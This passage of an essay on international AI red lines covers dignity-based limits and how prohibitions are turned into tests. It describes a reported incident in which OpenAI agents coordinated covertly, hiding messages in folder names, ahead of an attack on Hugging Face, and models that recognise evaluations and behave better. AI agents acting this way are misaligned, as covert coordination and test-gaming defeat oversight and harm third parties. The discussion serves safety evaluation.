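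The duty to consider and answer is strictest when the decision is to kill. A weapon that selects its own targets matches people against a pattern, and nobody considers the particular person it kills. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such weapons "morally repugnant" and said international law must ban them, in a speech to governments in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). UNESCO is less strict and recommends that people not hand life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule". At the London meeting that The Future Society summarised, experts discussed requiring explicit human confirmation before any lethal attack. No binding treaty contains such a rule, although the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

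The hardest objection is that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, in which case more people would die under the ban. Defenders of a dignity limit have to accept this openly, as the German court did when it struck down a law that might have saved people on the ground. If they reply instead that autonomous weapons are inaccurate, they are making a safety argument, which would no longer hold if the weapons became more accurate.

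Drafters also have to allow automatic rescue. An implanted defibrillator detects a failing heart and shocks it within seconds, because there is no time to ask a doctor. UNESCO recommends that people always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Read literally, that could forbid an AI version of this device. The limit makes more sense if it covers decisions to kill or to withhold rescue.

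### A person who decides and answers

Guterres also called for humans to make the decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, where "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer." UNESCO similarly says it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. The experts in London discussed more specific rules, which would bar AI from setting criminal sentences or deciding whether to separate children from their parents, and give everyone a real way to challenge an AI-influenced decision that materially affects their life.

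Deciding a case and answering for the decision are different duties, and an organisation can meet one on paper while neglecting the other. An official who confirms 200 refusals in an eight-hour day formally decides every case, but has less than two and a half minutes for each and probably couldn't explain many of them a week later. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group Global Partners Digital, warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output as objective, which makes hurried approval more likely. The London experts worried about the same problem in military systems, because an outsider can hardly tell real review from rubber-stamping. It is easier to check whether an official can answer for a decision, because an inspector can pick a refusal at random and ask the official responsible to justify it.

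### A refused benefit claim

Connections between agents make it harder to find anyone who can answer for a decision. Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies for disability benefit. The benefits office's agent requests a fitness-for-work score from a private medical assessor's agent, which checks with a payroll-data company's agent whether the applicant has worked recently. The payroll agent reports recent earnings because a former employer paid the worker overdue holiday pay last month. The assessor's agent then raises the fitness score from 55 to 70. The office refuses anyone who scores above 60, so it sends a refusal letter the same afternoon. Every agent had permission for what it did, and none of them falsified anything or broke into a system, so none crossed a safety limit.

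UNESCO recommends that people know when AI makes or informs a decision about them, but it does not specify which of the three organisations here should tell the applicant. Only the office writes to the applicant. Its letter can mention its own agent and the assessor's, but the office may not know that the payroll company took part, because the A2A protocol hides what another agent does with a request.

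Nobody can give the true explanation until someone compares the records of the office, the assessor and the payroll company. The office knows only that the score was above 60. The assessor knows that recent earnings raised the score, but may refuse to disclose its formula on the grounds that it is a trade secret, an obstacle that the London experts also raised. The payroll company can see that the payment was holiday pay, but does not know about the claim.

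UNESCO recommends that people be able to take their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. An official at the benefits office could overturn the refusal, but not if they are only allowed to run the agents again, because they will get the same answer. Only the payroll company can correct its own record, and until it does, the mistake may return at the next annual review.

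A workable limit would put the duty on the organisation that issues the decision, because the applicant already knows who that is. Before refusing a claim, the benefits office would have to find out which other organisations took part and get a reason from each. If an agent further down the delegation chain could not give a reason, the office could not use that agent's answer against the applicant. A named official would then decide and sign. The office's agent could still approve claims on its own, which would leave officials more time for refusals. Some approvals would be wrong and cost public money, but they would not leave a sick person with no one to ask. Refusals would be slower, and applicants who wait months for a decision aren't treated well either.

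The refusal might also have been correct. If the applicant really had gone back to work, they would have lost nothing they were due. But they would still have been entitled to know how the office reached its decision and to dispute it, so a correct decision is not enough to satisfy this limit.

### Pretending to be human

Suppose an AI travel agent phones a hotel at midnight, gives a made-up name and chats with the receptionist in a natural voice. The booking is real and the hotel gets paid. But the receptionist stays on the line after her shift to be kind to a tired traveller who does not exist. Like Kant's lender, she cannot consent to what is really happening because she does not know about it.

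UNESCO recommends that users be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, refuse the interaction, and ask for a person. The word "users" is too narrow for connected agents. The receptionist isn't a user of the travel agent and never chose to deal with it. These protections should cover anyone an agent contacts, which matters in practice because phone assistants connected through A2A now place calls.

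Disclosure can also be lost when a message is forwarded. The travel agent may identify itself properly to the hotel's agent, which then forwards the request to the night porter as a message "from the guest". The label therefore has to stay on the message when it is forwarded. A right to refuse also has a drawback, because a traveller who cannot speak may depend on an agent to make calls and would be cut off by a receptionist who hangs up on machines. Disclosure may still be the easiest dignity limit to test, since a tester can call the agent, ask whether it is human and check the answer.

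### Manipulation, above all of children

Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, while manipulation exploits their weaknesses and usually fails once they notice it. For example, an agent that has learned that its user spends more when tired might wait until eleven at night to suggest expensive hotels. This would be manipulation even if everything the agent said about the hotels were true and the user enjoyed the stay.

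UNESCO asks states only to pay special attention to the use of AI to exploit people's cognitive biases, whereas Global Partners Digital wants to prohibit manipulative systems. The London experts discussed keeping a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create romantic attachments on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. They found this limit hard to define because effects differ from person to person and often appear late. Several feared that regulators would never act if they waited for numerical proof of harm.

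Focusing on dignity avoids part of this problem. The experts singled out hidden loyalty, in which a system secretly serves its provider while appearing to serve its user, as a mark of unacceptable manipulation. An inspector can look for it without proving that it harmed anyone. If hotels pay the company behind an AI travel agent to put their rooms first, contracts and payments will show it, even if no guest ends up in a worse room. Connected agents create many opportunities for such deals, because the traveller sees the recommendation but not the negotiations that led to it.

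Children need more protection because they are still learning to recognise when someone is trying to manipulate them. In Geneva, Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach. Companies must prove through child-specific testing and independent oversight that the system is safe. They must prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to a person who can help. Later that month, in Shanghai, he repeated that companies must prove a system is safe before a child uses it, as UN News' *Guterres* reports.

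These are mainly safety rules, aimed at harms such as abuse and self-harm. Guterres also spoke of machines that deceive children by posing as friends. Here protecting dignity goes further than protecting safety, because a lonely child may be happy with such a friend. But a blanket ban on children's access would be a crude remedy. Some of the London experts warned that it could restrict children's freedom of expression and association, and keep them from learning to live with AI.

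### Scoring and surveillance

UNESCO's firmest recommendation is that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. These practices fail both demands, because the people they affect may not know about them and have nobody to answer their objections. Many of those people lose nothing measurable. After the 2001 attacks, German police searched large sets of personal data for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until they received orders. Kett-Straub's *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* explains that in April 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court prohibited such searches without a concrete threat, basing its ruling partly on the dignity article. An innocent man whose record the police checked and discarded might never have noticed, but the state had still treated him as a possible terrorist without any particular reason to suspect him.

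Global Partners Digital argues that mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing reduce people to "objects of control". It reserves red lines for systems whose purpose is itself harmful, so that no safeguard would be enough. It also says that such limits are not radical, because human rights law already restricts practices that are not lawful, necessary and proportionate. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a proportionality test weighs benefits against harms, which a red line is supposed to rule out. The German screening decision also allowed searches when there is a concrete threat, so its limit is conditional. Human rights treaties bind states directly and reach companies mostly through national law, although the group says that human rights law binds both.

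Connected agents could also produce a social score that nobody decided to create. Suppose hotel agents exchange short notes about guests, such as "complained twice" or "paid late", and within a year a guest with three bad notes can't find a room in the city. A use limit would be hard to apply here because no person chose the forbidden use. A behaviour limit would work better if it stopped agents from sharing judgements about a person for a purpose other than the original one. A hotel could still record an unpaid bill, but its agent could not send that record to other hotels.

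### Whether dignity is too vague to enforce

In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vaguer ways of asking for respect for persons or their autonomy. Most of the limits above seem to confirm this. The receptionist's complaint is about consent, the benefit applicant's is about fair procedure, and the objection to mass screening is about privacy. A judge could apply each of these limits even if it didn't mention dignity.

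*The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the replies to Macklin, found that some attacked a position she did not hold. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* offers a better reply. It argues that if dignity were only autonomy, neither a person who freely agreed to become a slave nor someone in dire poverty would suffer a violation of dignity. Few people apart from some libertarians would accept that. The article concedes that ethicists could replace "dignity" with "intrinsic value", or with autonomy and a list of basic rights, but points out that the same method would also let them abolish rights, as Bentham and Marx wanted.

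Macklin's view is harder to apply to people who cannot reason for themselves. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses court cases about gravely ill infants. It reports that Suzy Killmister, one of Macklin's critics, defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles. That definition excludes infants, and the paper argues for extending the concept to them. The care-home resident raises the same problem, because her illness may have taken away most of her ability to choose. Respect for her autonomy would then give the staff only a weak reason not to deceive her. UNESCO's text covers her more directly, because it says that nobody should objectify people who receive care or help from AI systems, and names older people and the ill.

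Dignity therefore seems to be a real reason to set limits but too vague a term to use in them. An instruction to "respect human dignity" would give an agent, or the engineer testing it, almost no guidance. Even the German court says that judges must decide case by case whether an act treats someone as an object. The instruction "Tell anyone you contact that you are an AI system" needs much less interpretation. Drafters can use dignity to explain why a rule exists and whom it protects, but leave the word out of the rule itself.

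### The cloning declaration of 2005

States have already tried to agree on a limit on technology based on "dignity". A treaty on human cloning was proposed in 2001, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*. Governments agreed that nobody should use cloning to produce a baby. Some also wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain cells for research or treatment, but others would accept only a ban on cloned babies.

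In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone debate on a human cloning treaty for two years, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. A year later the committee abandoned the treaty in favor of a non-binding declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

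In the United Nations declaration on human cloning, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes the ban total, or "to the extent that", which lets each state decide which cloning is incompatible with human dignity. The press release from the United Nations (2005) shows governments choosing the reading that suited them. Nigeria called human cloning a direct assault on human dignity. South Korea voted against the declaration and argued that therapeutic cloning would reaffirm dignity by relieving suffering. South Africa abstained, called the wording deliberately ambiguous and saw no conflict between the declaration and therapeutic cloning. Norway banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but voted no because the declaration lacked consensus. Britain said the declaration would not affect its support for stem-cell research.

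Singapore's delegate pointed out that every state still wanted to ban the cloning of babies. Governments failed to agree on that narrow ban because some insisted on a broader one, and using the word "dignity" hid their disagreement without resolving it. An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Governments that would all require agents to identify themselves as machines might disagree about whether a police camera network violates dignity, and a treaty that combined the two issues could fail to secure either rule. The unanimous vote for UNESCO's recommendation isn't strong evidence against this, since a government can support a voluntary ban on "mass surveillance" while maintaining that its own cameras don't qualify.

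### Handing governing decisions to AI

In November 2026 leaders of the AI industry argued in public about whether people should ever let AI govern them. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. The article relied on unnamed sources. According to the article, they reason that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

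Leaders of rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, although not everyone there thinks a handover would be good.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that he compared government by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished governing a society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called handing over government "a terrible idea" but had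 mixed views on tasks and accepted that some uses might need limits, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

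Amodei's earlier remarks support parts of both accounts. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which fits his category of tasks. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. But in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think is worth rewarding in people. Their judgments would perhaps rest on values derived from human ones, but this role is hard to describe as a task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks. Anthropic says that he has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stands by its report.

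Castro suggests that the executives may be closer than they sound, and Altman too has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Their common position leaves open where a task ends and government begins. Sorting 10,000 claims is a task to the benefits office, but it is government to an applicant whose claim the office refuses. Two companies could both promise never to let AI govern and still sell the office an agent that refuses claims without a person's involvement.

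Like the argument for shooting down the plane, the argument from results weighs lives against people's standing. But the passengers never agreed to die, whereas a society could vote to let AI make certain decisions. UNESCO accepts that people may cede control in limited contexts as long as the choice to do so remains theirs. The example of voluntary slavery suggests that such consent stops being valid when people give up the power to withdraw it. A city that lets an AI system set its bus timetables can reverse that decision next year. But if a tax authority's staff have forgotten how to run the tax system without AI, the government may keep the legal right to take back control and have no practical way to do so.

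The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar worry on a larger scale. He fears that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, even though nothing dramatic will have happened. A ban on handing government to AI would not prevent this, because nobody would ever have decided to hand it over.

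## How a prohibition is turned into a test

Nobody can test for a red line until someone has decided what counts as crossing it. Even with a limit that sounds clear, such as "agents must not communicate outside sanctioned channels", two inspectors could read the same log and disagree about whether an agent had broken it. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, used the phrase "outside sanctioned channels" to describe which instructions OpenAI will train its models to distrust.

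### From a sentence to a check

It is safer to define "communicate" as one agent writing something that another agent reads than as one agent sending another a message. OpenAI's agents put some of their messages in the names of folders, which a scan of ordinary messages would miss. The broader definition covers any format, including formats that nobody has thought of yet.

Testing whether a channel is "sanctioned" requires a list of approved channels. Suppose the company behind a travel agent keeps such a register. Each entry names the person responsible, the agents that may use the channel and the task it is for. The task matters because OpenAI provides a collaboration tool for agents that share a task, and the agents in the July incident did not share one. A channel between two companies would need an entry in both registers. Otherwise the hotel could approve a channel that the travel company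 cannot inspect.

Under these definitions, a travel agent that writes "arriving at midnight" on a hotel's booking form is using a sanctioned channel. If it posts a staff discount code among the hotel's guest reviews, and another travel agent reads and uses it, the agents have crossed the red line.

A tester also needs signs to look for. The system can log each time an agent writes to a place that other agents can reach, and each time another agent opens what it wrote. Testers can also check the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI used AI monitors to read it and found that severe cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. But OpenAI had improved those monitors after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so they may do worse against a new method.

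Testers next choose what to count. One option is to count runs, where a run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, and measure the share with at least one crossing. If testers counted messages instead, a single pair of agents that exchanged many messages could dominate the result.

A red line permits no crossings, but no finite number of tests can show that the rate of crossings is exactly zero. The limit therefore needs two thresholds. Before release, the developer has to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the rate is below a stated figure, such as one in 10,000 runs. Once agents are in use, a single confirmed crossing is a breach.

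Most doubtful cases will probably involve notes left in shared folders. If an agent saves a reminder for itself and no other agent reads it, the operator can log the note and delete it when the run ends. If another agent opens the note, the operator blocks access to the folder and a named person decides whether this was a crossing. If the second agent replies or uses the contents, it counts as a crossing, whatever either agent intended. Some accidents will count as crossings under this rule, but the unauthorised communication at OpenAI often began with this kind of accident.

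### What a developer can test before release

Limits on capability are suited to testing before release, because a tester can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. But compliance with limits on use depends on what people later choose to do. No test of a hotel's agent can show whether the owner will use it next year to track guests, so an authority has to rely on logs, complaints and witnesses afterwards.

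The communication limit is a behaviour limit, and tests can only partly check it. A developer can put agents in a simulated hotel-booking market and count how often they cross the limit, but the real market will contain other companies' agents, which may leave notes that the simulation did not include. The developer therefore has to test the agents before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

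Many proposed international red lines would require developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a given dangerous capability. Most national law is not set up for this, because it mainly restricts uses rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found only one prohibition on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities and none on offensive hacking capabilities.

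Capability tests also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being created. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits the computing power used in training as a substitute for limiting what the trained system can do, which nobody can confidently predict before training. Its strict limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors can estimate computing power, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount, so the treaty body would have to keep adjusting the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats writing good rules as an unsolved problem, separate from checking that states obey them.

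### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs the communication test 3,000 times and sees no crossing. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For n runs, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 runs the bound is 0.001, so a clean record is still compatible with a rate of 1,000 crossings per million runs. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs aren't enough to establish that.

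Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, can at best show that a model misbehaves less than once in 174 prompts. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. The number rises to about 30,000 for a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts, and to about 300,000 for one that misbehaves once in 100,000. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, so developers would need some other kind of evidence for the rarest harms.

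Kaur accepts that such tests can still be useful. If the worry is a model that misbehaves once in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts meet the same standard. A clean score on all 520 is then stronger evidence of safety than one failure is of danger.

Rare violations matter more when many agents are connected, because the chance that at least one agent crosses the line grows with their number. If 1,200 agents, the number that found one another in OpenAI's incident, each had an independent 0.0001 probability of crossing the line, the chance of at least one crossing would be 1 − 0.9999^1,200, or about 11%. The developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is as low as 0.0001. After only 3,000 clean runs, the developer can't rule out a rate of 0.001, and at that rate the chance of at least one crossing is about 70%.

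### Agents that fail together

These calculations assume that agents behave independently of one another. That is a poor assumption for agents that run on the same model, since an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest. Agents may also read the same message. More than half of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, which would be unlikely if 1,200 agents had each decided independently.

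In the extreme case, all 1,200 agents read one note, which has a 0.01% chance of persuading every one of them to cross. The chance of any crossing falls from 11% to 0.01%, but if it happens, all 1,200 agents cross at once. Both cases average 0.12 crossings per batch. An operator who can deal with one stray agent may be unable to deal with 1,200, so an average rate is not enough to describe the risk.

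A shared cause can also defeat layers of protection. Suppose an agent can do harm only by getting past two safeguards, and it gets past each of them one time in 100. If the failures are independent, it gets past both one time in 10,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single hidden factor decides both outcomes. The chance of getting past both is then one in 100, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

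The value of a clean test record also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and an agent fails all ten of its test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts. Agents that share a message board can build on one another's progress, so tests on isolated agents could badly overstate how safe a connected group is. Both figures assume that agents succeed no more often in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot confirm.

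Test scenarios can also be too alike, because testers often write a few and then vary the wording. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If 3,000 trials consist of 120 scenarios in 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the trials count as about 880 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1,000 to about 3,400 crossings per million runs, though Kaur cautions that this method is approximate.

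The loss can be much larger when agents interact. If an expert tries a hundred attacks and adapts each one to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial. By the same reasoning, a batch of 1,200 agents that can read one another's notes is one trial. A developer who wants 3,000 independent trials would have to run the whole group 3,000 times, each time from a fresh start.

### False alarms and automatic penalties

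Once the agents are in use, a monitor has to spot crossings among ordinary work. Suppose that 1% of runs contain a crossing, that the monitor detects 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the innocent runs. In 10,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a crossing | 100 | 90 |
| Without a crossing | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. If every alarm automatically cut off a hotel's access to the booking network, about 85% of the penalties would be for runs with no crossing. The problem gets worse as agents improve. If crossings became ten times rarer and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

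A second monitor could help. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones remain after both checks, so about three-quarters are real. But two monitors may well make the same mistake, for example by reading an agent's reminder to itself as a message to others.

The automatic response should therefore be reversible, such as pausing the channel and saving the logs, and a person should look at the evidence before anyone loses money or access. Even a pause does some harm, because some of those 495 innocent runs will belong to travellers who need a room that night. An operator might reasonably accept a less sensitive monitor on a channel that carries hotel bookings in order to get fewer false alarms, but the false alarms are probably justified on a channel that can reach a power station's controls.

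### Who has to prove what

When test results are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether an agent goes on sale. Suppose the limit is one crossing in 10,000 runs and the developer has 3,000 clean runs. If a regulator has to prove that the agent is unsafe, the agent can be sold, because nobody has seen a crossing. If the developer has to prove that it is safe, the agent stays off the market, because 3,000 clean runs are too few to rule out a rate of ten crossings in 10,000.

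IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing statement, puts the burden of proving safety on developers. The practical case for this is that the developer has the model, the logs and the money for another 27,000 runs. The objection is that for very rare harms no feasible number of runs would be enough, so a duty to prove safety by testing alone would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban for the worst harms, but they should argue for it openly.

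How much proof to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evidence has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an acceptable model misbehaves half as often as an unsafe one, and the unsafe one misbehaves in 1% of trials, this takes 915 trials without misbehaviour. It takes 9,204 if the unsafe rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The calculation requires someone to state how much worse one mistake is than the other, but it can't show whether 100 is the right ratio.

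*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

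One response is a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer sets out the risks, assumptions and evidence. For the communication limit, a developer could combine test runs that found no violations with proof that the network blocks every route not listed in the register. That proof is valuable because it doesn't depend on how the agents behave.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The model's output mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's real aims.

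Kaur's method can be used to estimate how much weaker a pass becomes as evidence of safety when models recognise the test. Suppose a test leads 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones to cross the line. Then 90% of safe models pass but only 10% of unsafe ones do, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If unsafe models often recognise the test and hold back, so that only 20% of them cross the line, 80% of them pass, and a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. A failure still counts, because the agent crossed the line even if it suspected it was being observed.

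Testers can check how reliably a test catches violations by running it on a model they know to be unsafe, called a positive control. For the communication limit, this could be a model that engineers have trained to leave notes for other agents. If the test catches it only half the time, a clean result for any other model deserves little trust. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how many their tests caught. Even a test that catches the control may miss the model on trial, if that model recognises the test and the control does not.

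Casper and Mindermann suggest removing cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it. For connected agents, the other agents may be one of those cues. A simulated hotel that always replies instantly and without spelling mistakes could be enough to reveal the test.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Many of these difficulties came up when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers about red lines for systems that automate AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits, a start-up and large technology companies.

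The researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw three difficulties. The first was specification, because making a limit more precise can make it fit the danger less well. The second was verification and enforcement. A researcher at a leading company expected that getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The third was timing and competition, since a limit could hold back useful work if it came too early and would be useless if it came too late.

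The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". That is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban on an act, so the answers apply only partly to a limit on communication. Timing is less of a problem for a communication limit, because agents have already crossed it. Enforcement is also easier, at least inside one company, which can read its own logs without spying on anyone else. The specification problem remains, because the register catches agents that use an unlisted route, but the real worry is agents that work together against people's wishes, which they could do over an approved channel.

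Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked directly. Field (2026) adds in a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that all of them wanted governments to become better at forecasting AI progress and preparing for it. Transparency doesn't avoid the problem of definition, though, because a company that has to report unauthorised communication still needs to know what to count.

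The interviews are more reliable evidence of what researchers argue than of how many researchers agree. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants were found through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants.

### Testing a model's values instead of its acts

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, an April 2026 working paper by Seulki Lee, proposes setting red lines on how a model ranks values, kinds of evidence and sources of information. For example, a model that ranks power near the top of its values would cross such a line even if it had never produced a harmful output.

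The test gives a model a scenario in which two values conflict and makes it choose one. Ten values, including security, power and benevolence, make 45 pairs. Each pair appears in 420 versions that vary the profession, the severity of the consequences and the time available, giving 18,900 questions. Two more sets of the same size cover evidence and sources. Lee gave all three sets to seven models, for about 397,000 choices in total, and calculated how often the models chose each option.

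Lee then defined 27 warning signals. All seven models ranked power ninth or tenth among their values, so one signal goes off if a model ranks it in the top five. Another goes off if a model chooses security in at least 95% of the comparisons that include it. Lee requires both an unusual ranking and an unusually large margin to confirm a risk. Either one alone only justifies watching the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano chose security 96.6% of the time and set off eight signals, far more than any other model.

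An outside auditor can easily repeat the test without having to judge whether a particular answer was harmful. But Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these choices predict what a model does when it acts freely. There is reason to doubt that they do, because some of OpenAI's agents judged the attack on Hugging Face to be unauthorised and took part anyway. A model that recognises tests could also pick the answers that testers want.

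The thresholds are another weakness. Lee derived them from the same seven models, so a ranking is "abnormal" if it differs from the other models' rankings, and a dangerous priority shared by all seven would look normal. Because a single model accounts for most of the confirmed signals, there is little evidence yet that the method can sort a wider range of models. Lee also founded and runs the organisation that published the paper, which makes independent replication more important.

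None of the 27 signals concerns communication between agents, and a good ranking might not prevent forbidden communication. An agent that ranks benevolence near the top could leave a note on a forbidden message board because another agent had asked for help. Lee presents the signals as a supplement to tests of particular acts. For this limit, a developer could at most use them to decide which models to test more thoroughly, and would still have to count how often the agents cross it.

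## Who can set the limits: scientists, campaigns, developers, governments and the United Nations

Before anyone can test agents for unauthorised communication, somebody has to choose the limit, approve the channels and decide how many test runs without a violation are enough. Whoever does this should understand the technology well enough to set the right limit, have some right to decide for people who had no say, and be able to enforce it when a company or government would prefer to cross it. OpenAI knew its own agents better than any outsider did and had the power to stop them, but Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI decide how much risk Hugging Face should run.

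### The scientists in Beijing

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed five red lines. These would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or misleading designers and regulators about their ability to do any of these. The scientists called the list incomplete and planned to add to it.

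IDAIS also described how governments could enforce it. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability, so that its government would know what companies were building there. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements, and international auditors would check them. A country that failed the audit would lose access to the global market. If the hotel's agent ran on a model from such a country, a travel company elsewhere could not do business with it.

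This plan relies on the threat of losing customers for enforcement, so it needs no world police force. But it does need the largest markets to shut out products that their own companies may want to buy, and somebody has to appoint the auditors. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, though neither group is obliged to.

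The statement's main strength is its signatories' expertise, but that expertise answers only some of the questions involved in setting a limit. A computer scientist can estimate how often an agent will break into other people's systems. Whether one break-in per 10,000 runs is acceptable depends on who benefits and who gets hacked, and computer scientists have no special authority on that. The statement showed that experts from rival countries could agree on a text, but it didn't commit either country's government to anything.

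### What the Global Call asks for and leaves open

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried to turn this kind of agreement into political pressure. It was released on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's annual session, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign now has the support of more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, a deadline that now looks out of reach.

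Staff at the leading laboratories signed too, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers, but a chief scientist's signature is good evidence that someone who knows the technology is worried. Neither company is on the campaign's list of organisations, although the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

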